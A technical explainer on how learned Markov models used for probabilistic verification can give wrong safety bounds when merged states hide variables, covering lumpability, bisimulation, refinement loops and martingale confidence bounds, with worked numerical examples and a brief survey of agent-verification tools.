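# State abstraction errors and hidden state in learned Markov models used for verification

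## What a learned Markov model certifies and what it assumes

Probabilistic verification calculates how likely a system is to do something it must not do, such as a drone flying into a building or a software agent deleting the wrong files. This requires a model with probabilities in it. An engineer can get these from the rules of a dice game, but nobody knows them for a car in traffic or a program built around a large language model, so engineers estimate them from recorded runs. They sort the system's situations into a finite set of states, count how often each state follows each other state, and pass the resulting model to a model checker, a program that computes the probability of an unsafe event. The output is a bound on that probability with a confidence level, such as 95%.

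The confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for a bad choice of states, which can make the bound wrong by a factor of fifty even when every statistical step is correct.

### Chains, decision processes and intervals

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies 45, 50 or 55 km every half hour, depending on the wind. Each distance has probability 1/3, and the states are the total distances flown so far. The probability that the drone has flown only 90 km after an hour is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

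That multiplication relies on the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. Suppose instead that the wind stays the same for the whole hour. Each half-hour still has a 1/3 chance of strong wind, and a table of half-hour flights would look the same. But the chance of covering only 90 km is now 1/3, three times the chain's figure.

Whether the Markov property holds depends on the choice of states as well as on the system. A concrete state is a description of the system at one moment, detailed enough to fix the probabilities of what comes next. The property holds for concrete states by definition, but there are usually far too many of them to count the transitions between them. The modeller therefore picks a state map, a rule that assigns each concrete state to an abstract state, which is a set of concrete states that the model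 treats as one. A hidden variable is anything that affects what happens next but isn't recorded in the abstract state. The lasting wind is a hidden variable because the abstract state "45 km flown" includes both concrete states with a gale still blowing and concrete states with calm air. A state map can preserve the Markov property, but only if the choice of states meets certain conditions.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities also depend on a chosen action. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, and fixing it reduces the MDP to a Markov chain. An interval MDP replaces each exact probability with a range, such as 0.05 to 0.07. The ranges for each state and action must allow at least one valid probability distribution, so *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) requires their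 lower bounds to sum to at most 1 and their upper bounds to sum to at least 1.

A safety property then becomes the probability of reaching a bad state, either ever or within a set number of steps (the horizon). Model checkers usually compute it by value iteration, which starts by giving every bad state the value 1 and every other state 0. Each round replaces the value of every state that isn't bad with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. After i rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching a bad state from it within i steps. In an MDP, the checker uses the worst action at each state, or the action of a given policy. In an interval MDP, it also uses the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. It gives every successor the lower end of its range, then assigns the leftover probability to the successors with the highest values first, up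 to their upper ends.

### From logs to a bound

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to learn an interval MDP from data. The paper takes the states as given, whereas the version below starts with the state map.

1. Log runs of the system: a situation, an action, the next situation, and so on.
2. Apply the state map to every logged situation, so that each run becomes a sequence of abstract states and actions.
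3. Count. Let #(s, a) be the number of times the logs show action a in state s, and #(s, a, s′) the number of those times when s′ came next. The estimated transition probability is #(s, a, s′) / #(s, a).
4. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. The count #(s, a, s′) plays the part of the number of heads in #(s, a) tosses of a coin with unknown bias. A standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact tail probabilities of coin tossing. A state and action that the logs never show get the interval from 0 to 1.
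5. Run the model checker on the resulting interval MDP and report the worst case.

A 95% interval misses the true value up to 5% of the time, so among a thousand of them some will very likely be wrong. The usual remedy is the union bound, which limits the chance that at least one interval fails to the sum of the individual chances. To keep the overall chance of failure below δ, Schnitzer and colleagues allow each interval a failure chance of δ divided by the number of state–action–state triples. With 20 states, 3 actions and δ = 0.05, there are 1,200 triples, so each interval may fail with a probability of about 0.00004. The intervals are still only about twice as wide as separate 95% intervals would be.

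Even this purely statistical part can go wrong. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out that many tools sample, compute a bound, and collect more data if the bound is too loose, reusing the full confidence budget each round. This amounts to repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and they find that it invalidates the correctness proofs in six earlier works. They instead use confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, and their method needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

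A learned model can also miss transitions that never appear in the logs. No finite sample can rule out a very rare transition, and over an unlimited horizon such a transition can determine the verification result. To guarantee a property over an unlimited horizon, the engineer must either know in advance which transitions are possible or assume a lower bound on every non-zero probability.

### What the guarantee says

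If all of this succeeds, the result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling, the reported value is within ε of the true one. In the interval version, every true transition probability lies inside its interval with probability at least 1 − δ. When they all do, the interval MDP includes the true MDP, so the worst-case value of any policy bounds its true value.

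The probability 1 − δ refers to the randomness in data collection. If many teams each gathered their own logs and followed the same procedure with δ = 0.05, on average at most about one team in twenty would publish a wrong bound. The value 1 − δ is not the probability that this particular car is safe, nor is it the crash probability, which is the quantity being bounded.

For Schnitzer and colleagues, "the true value" is the value of an unknown MDP over the given states, which produced the data. Kueffner and colleagues also take such an MDP as input. Their theorems are sound if that MDP exists. But if a state map produced the states, its existence is a further claim that the confidence interval does not support. The chance of moving from s to s′ may depend on which concrete state inside s the system is in. In that case, the tosses in step 4 do not come from a single coin, and the interval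 encloses an average over the mix of concrete states in the logs.

Two errors therefore separate the reported value from the real one. Estimation error is the gap between a counted frequency and the probability it estimates, and it shrinks with more data, roughly with the square root of the sample size. Abstraction error is the gap caused by treating different concrete states as one. More data alone does not remove it. Write v̂ for the reported value, v∞ for what the same model would give with unlimited data, and v for the real probability. Then

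|v̂ − v| ≤ |v̂ − v∞| + |v∞ − v|,

and the ε of the guarantee limits only the first term on the right.

Researchers who work with continuous systems, where dividing space into boxes is plainly an approximation, tend to bound the second term separately. In *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2022) bound the probability that the real system and its finite model drift further apart than a chosen distance within the horizon. They shrink the safe region by that distance and subtract this bound from the model's probability of staying inside the smaller region. Kueffner and colleagues mention another option, widening the ranges of the interval MDP by the size of the abstraction error. Both methods aim for a sound abstraction, meaning a model whose range of behaviours includes every behaviour of the real system, so that its worst case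 is a valid bound. Intervals calculated from counts are not enough on their own to make an abstraction sound.

### A camera in two kinds of light

In this invented example, an obstacle is in view for three frames, and a car crashes if its camera misses the obstacle in all three. The camera misses with probability 0.01 per frame in bright light and 0.5 in the dark. One drive in ten is dark, and the light stays constant within a drive. Given the light, misses are independent across frames.

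An engineer who does not think about light collects 100,000 frames, each sampled independently across all conditions. The expected miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

If the sample shows exactly that rate, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0575 to 0.0605. This is a good estimate of how often the camera misses in a randomly chosen frame.

The engineer then builds a chain whose states are "no misses yet", "one miss", "two misses", "crash" and "obstacle seen", and uses the same miss rate p at every step. Value iteration gives p for the state with two misses, p² for the state with one, and p³ at the start. With p at its upper end the crash probability is at most 0.0605³, or about 0.00022, roughly one in 4,500 obstacles. The true figure is

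0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.0125,

one in 80. That is more than 50 times the certified bound.

The light is a hidden variable, and each miss is evidence that the drive is dark. After one miss, the drive is dark with probability 0.85, and the chance of another miss is 0.425. After two misses, it is dark with probability above 0.99, and the chance of a third is 0.498. The true probability of three misses in a row is therefore about 0.059 × 0.425 × 0.498, whereas the model gives 0.059 × 0.059 × 0.059.

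More frames do not help, as the same calculation at other sample sizes shows (again with a sample rate of exactly 0.059).

| Frames | 95% interval for the miss rate | Certified bound on a crash | True probability ÷ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0444–0.0736 | 0.00040 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 0.0575–0.0605 | 0.00022 | 57 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0589–0.0591 | 0.00021 | 60 |

The bound gets worse as the data grow. With 1,000 frames, the interval happened to be wide enough to offset a little of the abstraction error, but it narrows as the sample grows. Pooling the frames always makes three misses in a row look too rare when the miss rate varies between drives but stays constant within each, because the average of the cubed rates is always larger than the cube of the average rate.

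Ignoring a dependency is sometimes harmless. Schnitzer and colleagues study systems whose transition probabilities share an unknown but fixed quantity, such as the reliability of a radio link to a Mars rover. Giving each probability its own interval ignores this dependency, which makes the bound looser than necessary but still safe. The light is different because it changes from drive to drive and persists from frame to frame within a drive. No single chain with one fixed miss rate describes both kinds of drive, so no interval around that rate can capture the true behavior.

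Counting crashes over whole drives would have exposed the problem, and it doesn't require defining any states. In 10,000 drives with one obstacle each, about 125 would end in a crash.

### How the method developed

The natural alternative to learning a model is to estimate a probability directly from whole runs, which is the basic form of statistical model checking. In *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011) argued for learning a model because an engineer can use it to answer many different questions without sampling the system again, including questions about unlimited time, even though the observations are finite.

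Their algorithm adapts ALERGIA, a method for learning probabilistic automata that Sen and colleagues had already used for verification. It arranges the observed sequences in a tree and merges two nodes when the sequences that follow them have similar enough frequencies. The data therefore determine the states, within the limits of what the engineer chose to observe. Mao and colleagues proved that with unlimited data the learned chain gives the right probabilities for properties in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences such as "the network eventually becomes stable".

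For properties without a time limit, the proof explicitly assumes that the source is a deterministic labelled Markov chain, meaning that the observations so far always determine the current state. This assumption fails when there is a hidden variable like the camera's light. For properties with a fixed horizon, the result holds without this assumption, but only in the limit of unlimited data, and the data must be whole sequences rather than shuffled frames.

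In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, merging states caused little error. In the dice game craps, a first roll that neither wins nor loses becomes the "point", which the player must roll again before a 7 to win. The full model has nine states and keeps track of which point it is. Mao and colleagues recorded only that there was a point, and from about 4,250 games their algorithm learned a chain with four states. On 1,102 randomly generated properties, the learned chain's probabilities differed from the full model's by 0.005 on average. The error was small because the merged states are similar. The chance of rolling the point on any given throw is between 1/12 and 5/36 whichever point it is, whereas the camera's miss rates differ by a factor of 50.

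### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Much of the current work still concerns moving machines. Bahmani and colleagues, for example, test their algorithms on interval MDPs of a drone and a spacecraft. A tool builds these models by dividing the continuous state space into regions. The drone models have between 787 and 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions.

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn models for monitors that raise an alarm during operation, for instance when a plane approaches a runway with vehicles on it. They use interval hidden Markov models, in which the true state follows a Markov chain and the monitor sees only noisy readings of it. The model therefore includes the difference between the true state and the sensor readings. It still assumes that the true states and possible transitions are known, so learning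 would not add a relevant variable that was left out of the state list.

The newer application is to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists probabilistic model checking as one way to verify agents that behave randomly. In *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), the states are stages of the agent's work, such as "collect information" or "try to fix the bug", and the actions are tool calls. A model checker recomputes the chance of success as the logs grow. Developers define the states by hand, which Koohestani names as a limitation.

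*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates that step with a decision tree learned from the logs. The tree splits situations according to how well each split predicts the agent's next tool call. This criterion is easy to apply because every log records the next call, but two situations can lead to the same call and have quite different chances of ending badly. The prototype also uses raw frequencies without intervals and treats unobserved transitions as absent. It reports a maximum and a minimum probability, but that range reflects which tools the agent might choose and doesn't include estimation error or abstraction error.

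Two other systems take different approaches. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to guide the abstraction, and *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from agent logs and gives an explicit (ε, δ) guarantee for its predictions.

Another approach drops the independence assumption. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose security checks depend on fallible detectors, such as one for personal data. They compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the detectors' errors correlate. For the camera, such a bound would be the miss rate of a single frame, about 0.06, because three misses in a row cannot be more likely than one. This bound is valid, but it is nearly five times the true crash probability.

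## Choosing the states: which situations may be merged

Merging bright and dark drives ruined the camera's crash bound, but merging the different points in craps had almost no effect on Mao and colleagues' results. Whoever picks the states needs a way to tell these cases apart before running the model checker. An exact condition for merging states in a Markov chain has been known for more than sixty years.

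### The condition for merging without loss

Kemeny and Snell introduced the condition in 1963 under the name lumpability. Grimmett and Holmes (2025), in *Coalescence in Markov chains*, restate it for a chain that moves from concrete state i to concrete state j with probability p(i, j). Divide the concrete states into groups. The grouped process is a Markov chain if and only if, for every pair of groups A and B,

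Σ p(i, j) over all j in B is the same for every i in A.

Members of A must agree on the total probability of moving to B, but they may differ in where inside B they land.

In this hypothetical example, a merge passes for one warehouse robot and fails for another. Each robot drives in the left aisle (L) or the right aisle (R), and the run ends when it docks or collides. The engineer wants to merge L and R into a single state, "moving".

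| From | To L | To R | Docks | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (both robots) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| R (robot 1) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| R (robot 2) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Robot 1 passes the test for merging the two aisles, because from either one it keeps moving with probability 0.8, docks with probability 0.19 and collides with probability 0.01. A run therefore ends in a collision with probability 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 whichever aisle it starts in, and the merged chain gives the same probability.

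Robot 2 fails because a collision is ten times more likely from R than from L. Suppose all its logged runs start in L. Each run spends an average of 2.5 steps in each aisle, so the pooled counts approach a collision rate of 0.055 per step, and the merged chain gives 0.055 / 0.2 = 0.275 for a whole run. That happens to be right for runs that start in L, but the merged chain also gives 0.275 for runs that start in R, for which the true figure is 0.425.

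This dependence on the start is typical of a failed merge. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, review the continuous-time version of the theorem, in which the merged process is Markov for every starting distribution exactly when the condition holds. They write the merged transition rate as an average of the concrete rates, weighted by the long-run share of time the chain spends in each concrete state. If the condition holds, the rates are equal and the weights drop out. Otherwise the weights remain, and in general the merged process isn't Markov. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) describes a weaker property, weak lumpability, which requires the merged process to be Markov for at least one starting distribution. A merge with only this property could pass every test on logs that start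 one way and fail when the system starts another way.

The exact condition almost never holds by chance. Grimmett and Holmes show that if a chain's transition probabilities are drawn at random, then with probability one, two states in the same group differ even in their probability of staying in that group (leaving aside trivial groupings). Exact merges come from structure, such as interchangeable components or a variable that does not affect anything mentioned in the property.

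Putting every state into a single group always satisfies lumpability, as Romanello and colleagues note, but it is useless because the crash then shares a group with everything else. Larsen and Skou's probabilistic bisimulation rules this out by also requiring the members of a group to have the same label, such as "crash" or "no crash". *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as lumpability adapted to chains with labels. In an MDP, the probabilities must agree for each action. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL, a standard language for statements such as "the probability of ever crashing is below 0.01", so *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) recommends grouping them before any analysis. In models with choices, however, two states can satisfy all the same PCTL formulas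 without being bisimilar. Merging only bisimilar states therefore guarantees the answer but can leave more states than are necessary to check the property.

All of this assumes known probabilities, but a learned model has only estimates. Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, point out that states that are bisimilar in the real chain usually differ slightly in a sampled one, so an exact test on the counts merges too little. This leaves the model larger than necessary but does no harm, whereas merging too much can cause serious errors. Fatmi and colleagues compare a state that loops to itself forever with one that loops with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moves to a state with a different label. The two are bisimilar at ε = 0, but for any positive ε the second eventually leaves with probability 1. If leaving leads to a crash and ε is one in a million, the probability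 of a crash is about 0.001 over a thousand steps and 1 over unlimited time. For this reason, approximate bisimulation, which tolerates small differences and bounds their effect, works best with a limited horizon.

### A point on a circle

Merging states can destroy the Markov property even in a simple system. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a point on a circle moves a quarter turn at each step, plus a random extra of up to 18 degrees. The point's exact position is a concrete state, since the next position depends on nothing else. If we record only which region the point is in, the Markov property is lost. The point can move from region A2 to region A1, but the sequence A1, A2, A1 never occurs, so the next region depends on more than the current one.

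Let A1 be the quarter of the circle from 0 to 90 degrees and A2 the rest, and let the extra be equally likely to take any value in its range. The point spends a quarter of its time in A1 and always leaves at the next step, so in the long run one step in three from A2 must lead back to A1. Counting transitions therefore gives a probability of 1 for moving from A1 to A2 and 1/3 for moving from A2 to A1. In the resulting chain, a point that starts in A1 is back there two steps later with probability 1/3. The real point can't do this, because two steps move it by 180 to 216 degrees, which takes it from anywhere in A1 to somewhere between 180 and 306 degrees, inside A2.

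| Back in A1 within | One-step model | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 4 steps | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 7 steps | 0.91 | 1 |

If A1 is the unsafe region, the model overestimates the risk over three steps and underestimates it over four. Its one-step frequencies are all correct, as is its average time between visits to A1 (four steps), so comparing those with fresh data would not reveal the error. The error arises because A2 violates the lumpability condition. A point at 100 degrees cannot reach A1 at the next step, while a point at 300 degrees must. Smaller regions would reduce the error, as would conditioning the model on the previous region as well as the current one, the remedy Banse and colleagues develop.

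### Grids, clusters and the rare dangerous state

Few engineers start from groups of states that they know to be lumpable. For physical systems, they usually use a grid, which divides each recorded variable into ranges. If nearby points move in similar ways, smaller cells make the points in each cell more alike, so the abstraction error can be bounded in terms of cell size. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and dividing six variables into ten ranges each gives a million cells. If the grid leaves out a relevant variable, making the cells smaller does not remove the resulting error.

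Text, images and long tool logs have no obvious grid, so engineers often use clustering. They represent each situation as a list of numbers and group the lists that are close together. This merges situations that resemble each other, but the lumpability condition concerns what happens next. Similar situations often develop in similar ways, but clustering does not check this.

Both methods handle common situations better than rare ones. Suppose an abstract state covers a car's approach to a junction. In 999 of every 1,000 visits the road is dry and the car stops safely, and in the remaining one there is black ice and the car crashes with probability 0.5. The pooled crash probability is 0.0005. With a million visits, the 95% interval around it runs from about 0.00046 to 0.00054, but this interval describes only the average over both conditions, and the risk on ice is a thousand times higher.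 Even if the logs include road temperature, a clustering method that minimizes the average distance within clusters may merge the icy visits with the dry ones, because separating one visit in a thousand barely reduces that average. The pooled probability is right as long as ice stays that rare and occurs independently at each junction. It is wrong on a winter morning, or under a policy that prefers a shaded road.

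*Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case in a system with two regions, a and b. Every run that crosses from a into b lands on one line segment and returns to a at the next step. Every other point in b stays in b forever. Randomly sampled starting points almost never fall on the segment, so the counts give b a probability of 1 of staying in b. Merging the segment with the rest of b therefore removes the real sequence a, b, a from the model and adds the impossible sequence a, b, b. If a were unsafe, the learned chain would represent b as permanently safe, even though every real run that enters b from a returns to a one step later.

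### States that preserve a value or a policy

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, has a large literature on merging states, and an engineer may be tempted to take a state map from it. Li, Walsh and Littman ranked the merging criteria by strictness in 2006, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types. Bisimulation is the strictest, while looser criteria merge states that have the same best achievable reward or that only share a best action.

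These are sensible criteria for finding a good policy. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) extends a framework from Hutter's *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) and shows that near-optimal performance is sometimes guaranteed even when the merged process isn't Markov. Dropping the Markov requirement makes it possible to merge significantly more states.

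That guarantee does not extend to safety probabilities. For example, a robot in situation x can deliver a parcel worth 9 with certainty. In situation y, the same action delivers a parcel worth 10 with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot falls down the stairs and earns nothing. Both situations are worth 9 and have the same best action, so an abstraction that preserves optimal values may merge them. But the probability of a fall is 0 in x and 0.1 in y, and the merged state gets some average that depends on how often each situation occurs.

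Setting the reward to −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise partly fixes this. The optimal value then gives the lowest fall probability that any policy can achieve, and a value-preserving merge keeps it. But the deployed policy is rarely the safest possible. Two junctions where braking would always prevent a crash have the same optimal value, even if the deployed car brakes reliably at one and often fails to brake at the other. TriCEGAR has the opposite fault, because it groups states by the next tool call and ignores the outcome.

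If the engineer merges only situations with the same probability of an eventual crash under the deployed policy, the merged chain gives the exact crash probability, even though the chain may not be Markov. This works because each situation's crash probability is the average of its successors' crash probabilities, so a merged group satisfies the same equation whatever its mix of members. However, the engineer would have to know the crash probabilities before building the model that is supposed to compute them. The result also holds only for that policy and that property.

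### Learning features that keep the Markov property

Learned features can be trained to be Markovian. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) starts with a four-state example in which two concrete states share an abstract state B. A certain action always leads back to A from one of them and never from the other. Under random actions the two are equally common, so the merged model gives a probability of 0.5 for the move to A. Yet if the agent has just come from A, the true probability is 1. This difference persists however long the agent waits in B, so remembering a fixed number of steps would not restore the Markov property.

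They call an abstraction Markov if the abstract state alone gives the probabilities of the concrete states inside it, and earlier abstract states and actions add nothing. Two conditions together are sufficient. Write z and z′ for consecutive abstract states, and x and x′ for concrete states inside them. For every policy that depends only on the abstract state, and at every time step,

I(a | z′, z) = I(a | x′, x) and P(z′ | z) / P(z′) = P(x′ | z) / P(x′).

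Here I is the inverse model, the probability that action a was taken, given the states before and after it. The first condition means that the concrete states give no more information about the action than the abstract ones do. The ratios in the second condition measure how much more likely a state becomes once the previous abstract state is known. If the ratio were higher for one member of z′ than for another, knowing z would help to tell the members apart, and predictions would again depend on the past as well as on z′. The four-state example satisfies the first condition but isn't Markov, so that condition alone is not enough.

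A neural network that computes the abstract state is trained with two classifiers. One predicts the action taken between two consecutive states, and the other distinguishes truly consecutive pairs of states from shuffled ones. Training with these classifiers keeps the network from putting every observation in a single useless group. This can happen in simpler methods that train the network only to make its own next abstract state predictable, because the network can map every observation to zero.

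Allen and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid that the agent saw only as noisy images. Agents using the learned features did as well as agents told their exact position, but features trained with the inverse-model classifier alone did about equally well there. On a set of simulated control tasks, adding the method to a strong existing algorithm sped up learning in four tasks and slowed it in one.

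These results are encouraging for verification, but indirect. The experiments measure reward, whereas a safety case needs the error in a crash probability, which a small training loss doesn't bound. The theorem assumes that each observation identifies the concrete state behind it, so it doesn't cover hidden variables that the observation gives no information about. The definition also allows the mix of concrete states inside an abstract state to change with the policy and over time. Transition probabilities estimated under one policy may then be wrong for another, even if the abstraction is Markov under both.

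### Predicates, counterexamples and splits

Predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the logged variables, give the most readable states. The obvious ones to start with are those in the safety property itself, but they are usually too few. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, used only these predicates on 13 system configurations with two learning algorithms. Every learned model gave a probability of 1 for the event being checked, while the true values ranged from about 0.09 to 0.64.

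One of their systems, the crowds protocol, shows why. Users pass messages among themselves to hide who sent them, and the property limits the probability that eavesdroppers observe the real sender more than once. The predicate "more than once" is enough to state this. The model learned using this predicate has a state for "not yet" and a state for "yes", and moves from the first to the second with a probability of about 0.002 at each step, so given unlimited time it is certain to reach "yes". The real protocol stops after a fixed number of runs, so a prediction has to account for how many are left. Predicting the bad event therefore requires states that record everything affecting whether it will still happen, in addition to the facts that define it.

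Wang and colleagues' method, learn-abstract-refine, searches for the missing facts automatically. It starts with the predicates in the property, learns a chain from the abstracted logs (by default with the algorithm of Mao and colleagues) and runs a model checker. If the chain violates the property, the checker produces a counterexample, a set of paths to the bad event whose total probability exceeds the allowed threshold. The method then checks whether the real system follows those paths that often. If it does, the method reports a violation; otherwise, the counterexample is spurious and the abstraction is too coarse.

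To repair it, the method finds the transition whose probability in the chain most exceeds its observed frequency. It sorts the logged concrete states at the start of that transition into those that made the move and those that didn't, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's rule becomes a new predicate that splits the abstract state, and the loop starts again. For the crowds protocol, the new predicate compares two variables and in effect separates the last run from the earlier ones. In the smallest configuration, it lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.155 with only six states; the true value is 0.146.

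Deciding whether a counterexample is spurious is the weak point. With a full model of the system, a checker could calculate the real probability of the paths. Wang and colleagues have only the running system, so they sample new runs and apply a sequential hypothesis test. In their experiments the test has error rates of 5%, but these don't apply when the true probability is within 0.05 of the threshold. That margin is coarse for rare events. In all four crowds configurations, the true probability of the event is less than 0.03 below the threshold, so it falls inside the margin. For a threshold of one in a million, the engineer would need a far narrower margin and an enormous number of runs.

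A passing result is harder to trust than a failing one. The method splits states only after finding a counterexample, which happens only when the chain overestimates the danger or the system really is unsafe. An abstraction that underestimates the danger therefore passes at once. The camera chain, with its states fixed as before, would satisfy a limit of 0.001 in the first round, although the true crash probability is more than ten times that limit. Wang and colleagues prove that with unlimited logs a passing model implies a safe system, but their proof assumes that the learned chain converges to a merged version of the real system that covers all its behavior. A chain with a single averaged probability for each transition isn't guaranteed to do so unless the merge is exact. For finite logs, they claim only that the property holds if the learned model is correct, which still has to be checked.

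In their largest example, a simulated water treatment plant, the learned model gave the right verdict but a probability about a third too low. In one configuration, the raw-water tank runs too low with a probability of about 0.333, estimated from long simulations. After 20 rounds the method returned a chain with 974 states and a probability of 0.227. Both figures are below the 0.4 that the property allowed. Relearning the chain with the same predicates and a much larger set of logs raised the estimate to 0.300. About two-thirds of the gap was therefore estimation error, and at least part of the rest is probably due to the choice of predicates.

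Refinement can only split states along variables that the logs contain. Wang and colleagues assume that the logged variables capture the relevant behavior, and even that they completely determine what the system does next. If the camera's logs omit the light level, the classifier cannot separate bright frames from dark ones, however many counterexamples the checker produces.

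## Collecting data: what transition counts measure once states are merged

Splitting states by recorded variables rarely separates all the concrete states that behave differently, so most learned models still merge some of them. The transition counts from a merged state estimate an average of its concrete states' transition probabilities, weighted by how often the logged runs visited each one.

### The average behind a count

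The second warehouse robot's pooled collision rate of 0.055 was an average of the rates in the two aisles, weighted by the time its logged runs spent in each. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. Suppose the logs show action a in abstract state s a total of N times, and let ω(x, a) be the share of those N visits in which the system was in concrete state x. The observed frequency of moving to s′ then estimates

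T_ω(s′ | s, a) = Σ ω(x, a) · T(s′ | x, a) over all x in s,

where T(s′ | x, a) is the total probability of moving from x to any member of s′ under action a. Unless s satisfies the lumpability condition, the result depends on the weights, and the engineer can't read them off logs that record only abstract states.

Someone reducing a full model to a smaller one can choose how to weight the concrete states in each group. Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025) point out in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* that someone learning from data cannot, because the logging policy and the shape of the groups determine the weights. If the logging policy never changes and the system settles into a single long-run distribution, the observed transition frequencies converge to an average over the concrete states, weighted by the share of time the system spends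 in each. *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023) describes this procedure as "forcing the data into a Markovian model".

In a finite log, the weights depend on chance as well as on the policy, and they still change with each new sample. Two teams that log the same system under the same policy will usually get different weights, so they are estimating slightly different numbers.

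### Two visits that are not independent

The usual confidence intervals treat the transitions observed on repeated visits to a state as independent samples from the same distribution. Starre and colleagues use a chain with four concrete states and a single action to show that merging states can break this assumption. Abstract state A contains states 1 and 2, B contains only state 3, and C contains only state 4.

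| From | To B | To C | Back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (in A) | 0.6 | 0.4 | never |
| State 2 (in A) | 0.4 | 0.6 | never |
| State 3 (B) | never | never | always to state 1 |
| State 4 (C) | never | never | always to state 2 |

The run starts in state 1, so its first departure from A leads to B with probability 0.6. The second departure depends on the first. After B, the run returns to state 1 and goes to B again with probability 0.6. After C, it returns to state 2 and goes to B with probability 0.4. Overall, the second departure leads to B with probability

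0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the two departures were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 (the paper misprints this as 0.321). The real probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Someone who sees only A, B and C would find that a first move to B makes a second more likely.

Visits to a single concrete state aren't strictly independent either. The published version of *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2023) explains that a chain's return to a state is evidence about where it went after the previous visit. Strehl and Littman (2008) showed that the usual bounds still hold, but their proof requires every sample from the state to have the same distribution. Starre and colleagues prove that the usual bound also holds when the samples are independent but have different distributions. Neither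 proof applies when samples are neither independent nor identically distributed, which can happen in a merged state.

### The repair with martingales

The solution is to compare each outcome with the probability that applied at that moment. For each visit to A, we record 1 if the next state is B and 0 if it is C, then subtract the probability of B given the run's actual concrete state. From state 1, the difference is 0.4 with probability 0.6 and −0.6 with probability 0.4. From state 2, it is 0.6 with probability 0.4 and −0.4 with probability 0.6. Both average to zero, so although the past affects which state the run is in, it doesn't change the expected difference.

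A sequence whose terms are bounded and have an expected value of zero given all earlier terms is a martingale difference sequence. A gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets have this property, even if the gambler chooses each stake after seeing how the earlier bets went. Azuma's inequality limits how far such winnings can drift from zero. If no term is larger than b in absolute value, then

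Pr(Z₁ + … + Zₙ > t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2b²n)).

The sum of the differences for A, divided by the number of visits, equals the observed frequency of B minus T_ω. Azuma's inequality therefore bounds the error of the count without requiring independence.

To cover all next states at once, Starre and colleagues give each abstract state a value of +1 or −1 and repeat the argument with these values in place of 1 and 0. One choice of signs matches the signs of the errors and turns their sum into the total absolute error. Each term is now at most 2 in absolute value, and with k abstract states there are 2^k choices of signs. A union bound over all of them shows that the total absolute error exceeds ε with probability at most

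2^k · exp(−Nε² / 8).

Unlike a confidence sequence, this holds only for a number of visits N that the engineer fixes in advance.

### Sample sizes and what they buy

With three abstract states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires 8 × (ln 8 + ln 20) / 0.01, or about 4,060, visits to a given state and action. The bound for independent samples, (2^k − 2) · exp(−Nε² / 2), requires about 960.

The extra factor of four comes from the form of Azuma's inequality used here, not from the dependence between samples. This form assumes only that each term lies between −2 and 2. Given the concrete state, however, a term can take only two values, which are exactly 2 apart. A sharper standard form of the inequality uses that distance and gives the exponent −Nε² / 2 again, so about 960 visits are enough for dependent samples too.

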